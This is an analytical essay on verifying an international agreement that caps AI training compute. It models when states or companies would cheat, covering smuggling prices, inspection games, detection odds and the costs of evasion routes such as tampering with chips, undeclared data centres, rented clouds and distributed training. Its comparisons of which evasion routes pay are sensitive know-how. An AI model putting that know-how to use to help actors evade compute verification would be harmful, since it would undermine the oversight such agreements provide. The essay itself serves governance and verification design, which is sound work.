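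CSET calls the diversion of AI chips to China and other barred countries "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Many of the 4.5 million probably belong to small, law-abiding companies, so that figure is not an estimate of smuggling. But a violation involving 32,000 chips would not stand out in these totals, because it would be only 0.7% of the untraced chips.

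Prices are a little more informative. TechSpot reports black-market prices of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100 in China, which is 50% to 77% above the $30,000 used in these examples. For 32,000 chips, the extra cost would be roughly $480 million to $740 million. Spread over three years of continuous use, that comes to 57 to 88 cents per chip-hour, or about a fifth to a third of the current rental price.

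The premium is the least that buyers will pay, since some would presumably pay more if they had to. Buyers can also use chips in other countries remotely, which probably keeps the premium down. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A treaty that also covered rented chips would remove that option and might make evasion more valuable.

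Whether penalties deter smugglers depends on how often the authorities catch them. Suppose a smuggler earns a 50% premium on each shipment that gets through and pays a fine of twice the shipment's value when caught. Ignoring other costs, smuggling is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught on a shipment exceeds 20%. At a 77% premium, the threshold is 28%. The risk of prison would lower both thresholds for those who face it, but they may be middlemen rather than the buyers who want the chips.

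### Breaking a treaty the state has signed

A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips breaks an American rule that its government never accepted. If the deal is discovered, the seller may lose its supplier and the middlemen may face charges, but the buyer may lose little more than the chips. A state caught breaking a treaty loses the treaty, and its rival no longer has a reason to hold back. The size of the black market therefore shows how much buyers want chips, but not how readily a government would risk an agreement it signed for its own benefit.

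Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, model the treaty case as a game between two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. If one state breaks it, the other finds out sooner or later and joins the race. The race ends in a catastrophe with probability *c*, which leaves both with nothing. Otherwise one side wins an outcome worth *W* and the other gets nothing. If the state that cheats first wins with probability *w*, provided there is no catastrophe, cheating pays only when

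*W*(1 − *c*)*w* > 1

In the example, *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, so cheating is worthwhile only if the first mover has at least a 74% chance of winning. This threshold depends heavily on *W*.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of winning that makes cheating pay, if *c* = 10% | The same, if *c* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |
| 10 | 11% | 14% |

Two equal states that start racing at the same moment each have a 50% chance of winning. Where the table shows less than 50%, a state gains by cheating even if the other side notices at once, so better verification alone cannot make the agreement stable. With *c* at 10%, the table shows less than 50% when *W* is above about 2.2.

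A high enough risk of catastrophe makes cheating irrational however long the head start. By the inequality above, *c* has to exceed 1 − 1/*W*, or one in three when *W* is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*W*, which appears to be a slip.)

Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 reasonable for *W*, but they note that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would have a *W* between 2 and 10. They support the 10% figure partly with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A government would act on its own estimates, which could be much lower. The model also includes only two outcomes, total victory and total defeat, whereas a state might cheat for a modest lead and hope its rival would tolerate it.

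### How the agreement's terms change the prize

Cheating is more rewarding when the cap is far below the frontier. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of six each year, a run with *r* times the permitted computing gives a lead of about log *r*/log 6 years. The leads below are for a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations. Renting the computing for that run costs $190 million in every case.

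| Permitted size of a run | How far the forbidden run exceeds it | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 times | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ | 10 times | 15 months |
| 10²⁴ | 100 times | 31 months |

A low cap also makes smaller violations worthwhile. Under a cap of 10²⁴, a run at ten times the cap would give the same 15-month lead with only 3,200 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot a data centre only at roughly 10,000 chips, well above that number. Negotiators may still want a low cap if they think models above it are dangerous, but they would need stronger safeguards.

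The cap also has to cover more than the first stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the quality of the first stage does not determine how capable the finished model is. Radar Digital cites three Claude models with almost identical pretraining results that scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. If an agreement limited only pretraining, a developer could gain ground legally with more reinforcement learning. Developers would then have less to gain from cheating, but only because the agreement restricted so little.

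Allowing a wide range of other uses leaves chip owners with less to gain from evading an agreement, without weakening the cap. Suppose an agreement shuts down a fleet of 100,000 H100s completely. At $2.74 per chip per hour, the owner loses $2.4 billion a year in rent, which it could recover by secretly running the chips. If the agreement bans only large training runs, the owner can earn that money legally. The guaranteed fallback mode described earlier would also help if, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, it always permitted small computations and the running of models already judged safe.

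States could also share the benefits of AI. Harack and colleagues consider agreements in which states transfer chips, give each other access to AI systems or pool resources for a common project. They find that pooling can already be verified. In the game above, if sharing raised the value of compliance from 1 to 1.2, the chance of winning a state would need for cheating to be worthwhile would rise from 74% to 89%. However, a state has to believe that the benefits will continue. If its partners could withdraw them at will, it might prefer to build its own lead while it can.

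Finally, an unlocked chip is worth less if it will soon be obsolete. At the lower rental price, an H100 could earn about $72,000 with three years of use left but only $12,000 with six months left, before electricity and other running costs. In the earlier example with a 50% success rate, unlocking each chip cost $40,000 on top of the fixed cost, and recovering that $40,000 would take about 20 months of rent. Short lifetimes therefore discourage cheating for money, but they do less to discourage a state that needs its chips for a single 90-day run.

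### If the lead could be decisive

Some people expect advanced AI to give whoever has it first a lasting advantage. If a government believed that, *W* in the game would be enormous, and even a small chance of winning would justify almost any expense. Raising the cost of tampering from $600 million to $6 billion would not deter that government.

Taken literally, this argument is too strong, because a state that put unlimited value on winning would be unlikely to have signed the agreement. It would also have to put a similar weight on losing, and cheating might start a race that it would otherwise have avoided. Safeguards can also work by delaying a state, even if they don't deter it. If unlocking the chips takes two years, the state has to wait that long however much it values winning.

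Evading an agreement is also worth less than it looks, because a secret lead only helps if it is large, arrives in time and can be used. Under a cap of 10²⁵ operations, a training run of 10²⁶ gives a lead of about 15 months, and nobody knows whether that would be enough to overpower another state. The cheater would also need chips to run the finished model at scale, and time to build it into weapons or intelligence work. Each of these steps could expose the project, and a rival with nuclear weapons might be able to retaliate even if its AI were far behind.

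The rival can also catch up. Suppose both sides have enough chips and equally good methods. If the rival discovers the forbidden run six months after it began and needs one month to prepare its own, it will have a comparable model seven months after the cheat does, not 15. Aarne and Petrie argue that with nearly continuous verification, a cheat would have to complete its decisive action within perhaps hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. This argument is good if the chips report continuously and truthfully, but much weaker if the verifier relies on monthly inspections, which could take most of a year to find the tampering.

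The rival's response time also depends on what the chips do. If they only report how they are used, the rival can start its own run as soon as it decides to leave the agreement. If they refuse forbidden work, the rival must first unlock its chips, while the cheat has already unlocked its own in secret. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which one state finds a flaw that lets it unlock all of its own chips, then vetoes the update that would change the rules for everyone else. For this reason, they expect agreements that rely on verification to be more stable than agreements that chips enforce, unless a brief breach could be decisive.

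## When subversion pays

A chip owner who is thinking of cheating has to weigh the gain against the cost of the attack and the risk of getting caught. Let *V* be the value of evading the agreement and *C* the cost of defeating the safeguards. The verifier detects the violation with probability *d*, in which case the violator loses the gain and also suffers a penalty worth *S*. Cheating pays on average when

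(1 − *d*)*V* > *C* + *dS*

To deter it, the chance of detection has to be at least

(*V* − *C*)/(*V* + *S*)

Suppose evasion is worth $10 billion, tampering costs $1 billion and the penalty is $10 billion. The verifier needs a 45% chance of detection to remove the expected profit from tampering, or 90% if there is no penalty. If the prover has altered 1% of its chips and inspectors never overlook an altered one, reaching 45% requires inspecting 60 randomly chosen chips, and reaching 90% requires inspecting 230.

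Raising the cost of tampering deters violations more than raising the penalty by the same amount, because the violator always pays for the attack but pays the penalty only if caught. Adding $1 billion to the tampering cost *C* lowers the required chance of detection from 45% to 40%, while adding it to the penalty *S* lowers it only to 43%. If tampering costs $6 billion, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it, which takes 23 inspections.

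### Keeping part of the gain

A violator who has already trained a forbidden model and copied it elsewhere may keep much of its value after detection. If the violator keeps a share *h* of the gain, the required chance of detection rises to

(*V* − *C*)/((1 − *h*)*V* + *S*)

| Share of the gain kept | Detection needed with a $10 billion penalty | Inspections | Detection needed with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
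| None | 45% | 60 | 90% |
| Half | 60% | 92 | Deterrence impossible |
| All | 90% | 230 | Deterrence impossible |

Detection cannot deter a violator if the gain they keep after being caught exceeds the cost of tampering plus the penalty. In this example, with no penalty, a violator who keeps just over a tenth of the gain profits even if detection is certain.

The speed of detection therefore matters as much as its probability. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes using a power meter outside the chip to look for the regular rhythm of training hidden in a declared inference workload (running finished models). In a long run, the test detects most disguised training within a day. A 90-day run stopped after one day has done about 1% of its work, and the unfinished model is probably worth very little.

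### Why inspections should be random

The inequality treats the chance of detection as fixed, but the verifier also chooses how often to inspect. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) explains the idea with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay and the checks would waste money, but if they checked no one, nobody would pay. Neither extreme is stable, so inspectors and passengers both have to be somewhat unpredictable. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. Inspectors should check 5% of passengers, because a 5% risk of a €60 fine costs as much on average as the ticket, which leaves passengers indifferent between paying and dodging.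 The share who dodge the fare settles at 2.5%, where the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

If the fare doubled, inspectors would have to check 10% of passengers, but the share of dodgers would stay at 2.5%. That share depends on the cost of a check and what the inspectors gain by catching someone, not on how tempting it is to dodge.

A treaty verifier avoids some harm by catching a violation early, though it collects no fines. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $5 million and catching a violation saves the verifier $1 billion. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance that the prover is cheating exceeds 0.5%. If the prover cheated less often, the verifier would save money by inspecting less, and cheating would become attractive again. The rate of cheating therefore settles at 0.5%. If each inspection cost $50 million, it would settle at 5%. In this model, cheaper inspections reduce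 cheating even if they are no better at detecting it.

In the opening example, doubling the penalty to $20 billion would cut the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 45% to 30%. The verifier would then inspect less, and the rate of cheating would not change. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and notes that researchers have debated whether it holds when the game is repeated or has more players.

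The verifier can escape the paradox by committing in advance to a random inspection strategy. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that the other side then acts legally as long as inspections remain. A treaty should therefore fix the inspection budget and randomize only the dates and the choice of chips, so that a verifier who has found nothing for five years can't save money by skipping inspections. But if the yearly quota is fixed, a prover who can count the visits knows when the last one is over, so the quota should always leave some chance of another.

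In practice, Munich's inspections fell short of the model. The city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could begin checking tickets. A prover who learns of a visit from a flight booking or a visa application has the same advantage.

### When honest provers also pay

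False accusations weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. If an honest prover has a probability *a* of suffering the penalty by mistake, the required chance of detection becomes

(*V* − *C* + *aS*)/(*V* + *S*)

At *a* = 10%, it rises from 45% to 50% in the example. If every alarm led to the full penalty, it would be 58% at *a* = 26%, the chance of at least one false alarm in the earlier case of 300 inspections with a 0.1% error rate. Avenhaus finds that when false alarms are possible, legal behaviour is no longer stable if the verifier only chooses whether to inspect. It becomes stable again if the verifier always inspects and credibly announces how many false alarms it will accept.

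A commenter on the LessWrong post *a system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objects that calculations like these work only if a flag really means cheating, since otherwise a cheater could hide among the false alarms. The objection is fair for some detectors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current a chip draws reveals hidden training. One of its scores fell between 0.66 and 0.71 for hidden training, honest training and non-AI work alike, so an alarm based on that score would justify a closer look but not a penalty.

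### A company, a covert state and an overt state

A company is the easiest of the three to deter. If the commercial lead is worth $3 billion, as in the earlier example, tampering costs $300 million, and fines and lost customers would cost $6 billion, a 30% chance of detection is enough to deter the company. That takes 36 inspections if 1% of the chips are altered. A court can also order the company to delete the model, and managers may fear prison more than the company fears a fine. Petrie and Aarne point out that a company might use a firmware flaw that it could pass off as an accident. If the regulator could then impose only a $1 billion penalty, the required chance of detection would rise to 68%.

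A state that cheats in secret is harder to deter because no court can take the model away. Suppose tampering costs the state $1 billion and, if caught, it pays a $10 billion penalty but keeps half of the gain. If evasion is worth $10 billion, the verifier needs a 60% chance of detection to deter it. At $20 billion the verifier needs 95%, and above $22 billion even certain detection would not deter the state. Since a strategic lead is hard to value, nobody can say with confidence that a given level of inspection would deter a government.

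For a state that has openly left the agreement, *d* and *S* no longer matter, because its rivals already know and it has accepted whatever penalty follows. It will unlock its chips if they will be worth more than *C* once unlocked. Suppose they would be worth $10 billion if unlocked immediately, but lose half of that value with every six months of delay as rivals advance and the chips age. If unlocking costs $1 billion, a safeguard that takes the state 20 months to defeat removes the profit.

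Similarly, export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently, according to *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026). How useful the delay is depends on what the other states do with it.

### The rival's response as the penalty

In an agreement between two great powers, the main penalty for cheating may be that the other side stops complying too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, argues that verification deters cheating through this threat, without changing what either side stands to gain or lose.

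*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates the chance of detection needed to deter cheating on a pause in frontier AI development. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, while the rival gets 0.6. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the rival responds, so the verifier needs a detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or 32%, to deter it.

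That is encouragingly low, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement therefore relies on deterrence, which is a poor guarantee if one government misjudges the odds or values a lead more than the model assumes. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would accept in Gan's example. The most they would accept detects about 49% of violations within the first year.

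The time available to respond also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret project that starts later moves faster. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. Monitoring must therefore detect a secret project sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

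A delay in responding also shortens the agreement. If the compliant country needs one month to restart its own programme, the limit falls from 19 months to 15, and if it needs two months, the limit falls to 11. Unlocking chips that block forbidden work would add to this delay, which is a serious drawback unless the same locks slow the cheating country by at least as much.

These dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides some of them. The model also treats being overtaken for a while as a decisive loss, even though the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first in its simulation. The direction of the result is more reliable than the number of months, and it suggests that monitoring that is good enough when a pause begins may not be good enough two years later.

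### Whether a great power would face the penalty

All this assumes that someone would impose the penalty. The IAEA refers apparent breaches mainly to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action against themselves. Trade sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, and businesses on both sides would press for an exception. If the violator expects a $10 billion penalty to be imposed only 30% of the time, its expected penalty is $3 billion. The required chance of detection in the opening example then rises from 45% to 69%, and the number of inspections from 60 to 118.

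A threat to resume racing is more credible than a fine because it needs no one else's consent, but carrying it out must still be in the compliant country's interest. In Gan's model, restarting is worth it if the strategic position the country recovers outweighs the extra expense and the added risk of catastrophe. With Gan's figures, the recovered position is worth 1.2 and the expense and added risk total 0.8, so the threat is credible. Those figures put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if both countries race and 20% if only one does. If the chance with both racing were above about 53%, the compliant country would do better to hold back and let the cheating country win.

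That result conflicts with the game described earlier, in which a high enough risk of catastrophe always makes cheating irrational. In that game, Aarne and Petrie assume that the other side joins the race as soon as it detects a violation. But if a race is that dangerous, a ruthless government might cheat and bet that its rival would not dare to join. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model treats every violation as total, whereas real ones range from refusing a single inspection to running a secret data centre. A rival is even less likely to abandon a useful agreement over a small breach.

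Taking away a benefit is easier than imposing a punishment. A state that supplies chips or shares AI models under the agreement can stop, and may lose little by doing so. This penalty works best against a country that depends on those supplies, so it would be less effective if China made enough of its own chips.

### Other ways to evade an agreement

Making chips harder to tamper with deters a violator only if tampering is its best option. The inequality can also compare routes. A route pays if its full expected cost, *C* + *d*(*V* + *S*), is less than *V*. The table uses invented figures, with *V* and *S* both set at $10 billion.

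| Route | Cost (*C*) | Chance of detection (*d*) | Full expected cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with declared chips | $1 billion | 45% | $10 billion | None |
| Undeclared data centre with diverted chips | $1.5 billion | 30% | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Chips rented outside the agreement | $0.2 billion | 40% | $8.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Training spread over many small sites | $2.5 billion | 50% | $12.5 billion | Loss of $2.5 billion |

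This violator would build an undeclared data centre, even though it costs more than tampering. Tripling the cost of tampering would not change that choice. Raising the chance of finding undeclared sites to 42.5% would remove the profit from building one, but the violator would then rent chips instead.

Actual prices suggest that smuggling chips already costs about as much as tampering with declared ones, if tampering succeeds half the time. In the earlier example, unlocking 10,000 declared chips cost $289 million at a 90% success rate and $600 million at 50%. Buying 10,000 smuggled H100s at $50,000 each would cost $500 million, plus the building and the power. Hardening the chips further might therefore mainly encourage smuggling.

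Renting is far cheaper. At $2.74 per chip per hour, 10,000 H100s would cost about $59 million for 90 days. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese companies can legally lease computing from clouds in the United States or third countries, and considers cloud computing more than enough for training frontier models. Yet only one of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would restrict the use of clouds outside the agreement.

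A violator who rents compute can also split a run among several providers. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are optimistic that this can be detected, given realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can observe. Ansari cites other researchers who find it hard to detect unless the providers share information. Both views could be right, because a regulator can make the companies it oversees share records, but a state that controls its own cloud companies can withhold their records from the verifier.

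An evader could avoid conspicuous buildings by spreading training over many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an agreement that also limits the memory of unmonitored clusters. Under such a limit, the evader would need tens of thousands of sites, a great deal of disguised spending, and technicians to visit the sites, any of whom could report the project. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but it is unclear whether the method can keep pace with frontier models. For now, it looks like an expensive way to train a large model in secret, but more practical for a small one.

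### Whether hidden chips are the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips will be the first task to fail as violations get smaller. Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one and, in the worst case, have them switched off. So few factories make new chips that states could track every chip or halt production. But the smaller a hidden data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

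A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. In a test, one program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and with 100, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container. Power records are not much more help, because millions of mid-sized commercial customers have similar loads.

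These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They estimate that around a million chips are truly unaccounted for, a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The earlier estimates of violation size were 32,000 chips for a run near the frontier and 3,200 for one a tenth as large. The larger run could perhaps escape notice with careful concealment, and the smaller one probably could with little concealment.

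The argument is persuasive about the direction of the problem, but the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Chips have a working life of about three years, so if states did track every new chip, most of those hidden at the start of an agreement would soon be worn out or obsolete. Hidden chips would therefore be most dangerous in the first few years.

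Koopmanschap and Barten are also optimistic about monitoring known chips. They count it as technically solved because complete shutdown is always available, but a state might refuse to switch off billions of dollars' worth of chips just because its rival doubted the meters. If states refuse, tampering with declared chips could be the first weakness after all.

Even so, two of the eight proposals contain no measure for finding hidden chips. Avenhaus reports that inspectors who divide their effort among several kinds of target should put the most into those where cheating is most profitable. By that rule, once a hidden data centre becomes a better option for a cheater than tampering with chips, a verifier should stop paying for more tamper-resistant chips and spend the money on looking for hidden data centres.

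### Combining layers of verification

No single method has to catch every violation. Baker and colleagues propose six layers that they describe as "largely independent": security features on the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three independent layers each detect half of all violations, one violation in eight escapes all three, so together they catch 87.5%. That is well above the 45% needed in the opening example, but slightly short of the 90% needed with no penalty.

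The result depends heavily on whether the layers detect violations independently. Suppose each layer still detects half of all violations, but in one case out of five the violator has a method that defeats all three. The combined chance of detection falls to 76%. If all three layers catch the same violations, the combined chance is only 50%, because the second and third layers add nothing.

Some of the technical layers do depend on each other. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assumes that the declared work really ran and leaves checking this to other methods. If a prover can fake the declared work, the power reading is much weaker evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* found a similar problem at the start of monitoring. Its detector learns normal operation from reference recordings, and when those recordings included hidden training, it could no longer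 detect that training. The verifier therefore needs some recordings made when the operator could not have been training, and so needs another way to control the machine.

An attack that a small, loyal team can carry out using a firmware flaw would simultaneously weaken all three layers that rely on people.

An undeclared data centre is a still worse case. It has no approved chips, taps or meters, so all three technical layers fail together, however good each one is. The verifier can't interview staff at a site it doesn't know about, which leaves only intelligence and informants. A violator takes these weaknesses into account when choosing its route, so the verifier should calculate the combined chance of detection separately for each route and judge the whole system by the lowest.

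Extra layers also cause more false alarms. The verifier could reduce these by acting only when at least two layers agree, but with three independent layers that each detect half of violations, this would cut the chance of detection from 87.5% to 50%. It would be better to let any one layer trigger a closer inspection and to penalize only violations that the inspection confirms.

### How secure is secure enough

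Petrie and Aarne argue that safeguards should be secure enough that the cost of getting round them outweighs the benefit "for most actors in most circumstances", but need not withstand every attack. This standard makes practical sense. A safeguard that deters companies, smugglers and smaller states leaves inspectors and intelligence agencies with only a few countries to watch. The standard also lets states use imperfect hardware now, when the alternative may be no verification at all.

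The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor example for Petrie and Aarne to use in support of the standard. They credit it with making secret violations more costly, but it has no inspection system of its own, and any added cost did not deter the Soviet Union from running a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

Whether a safeguard deters "most actors" is also the wrong test for a treaty between two rivals. A safeguard that deters every country except the United States and China fails at its main purpose. The countries it fails to deter are unlikely to be random, because those with the most to gain from cheating also have the best laboratories, the most chips to practise on and the least reason to fear a penalty.

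A more useful standard would specify the violator and the violation. For example, negotiators could require that unlocking 30,000 chips would take a state with its own chip laboratories at least $2 billion and 18 months, with at least a 60% chance of detection within the first month of trying. Paid attack teams could test the cost and the delay, and trial inspections could test the chance of detection. Each government would still have to judge whether those figures were enough to deter the other.
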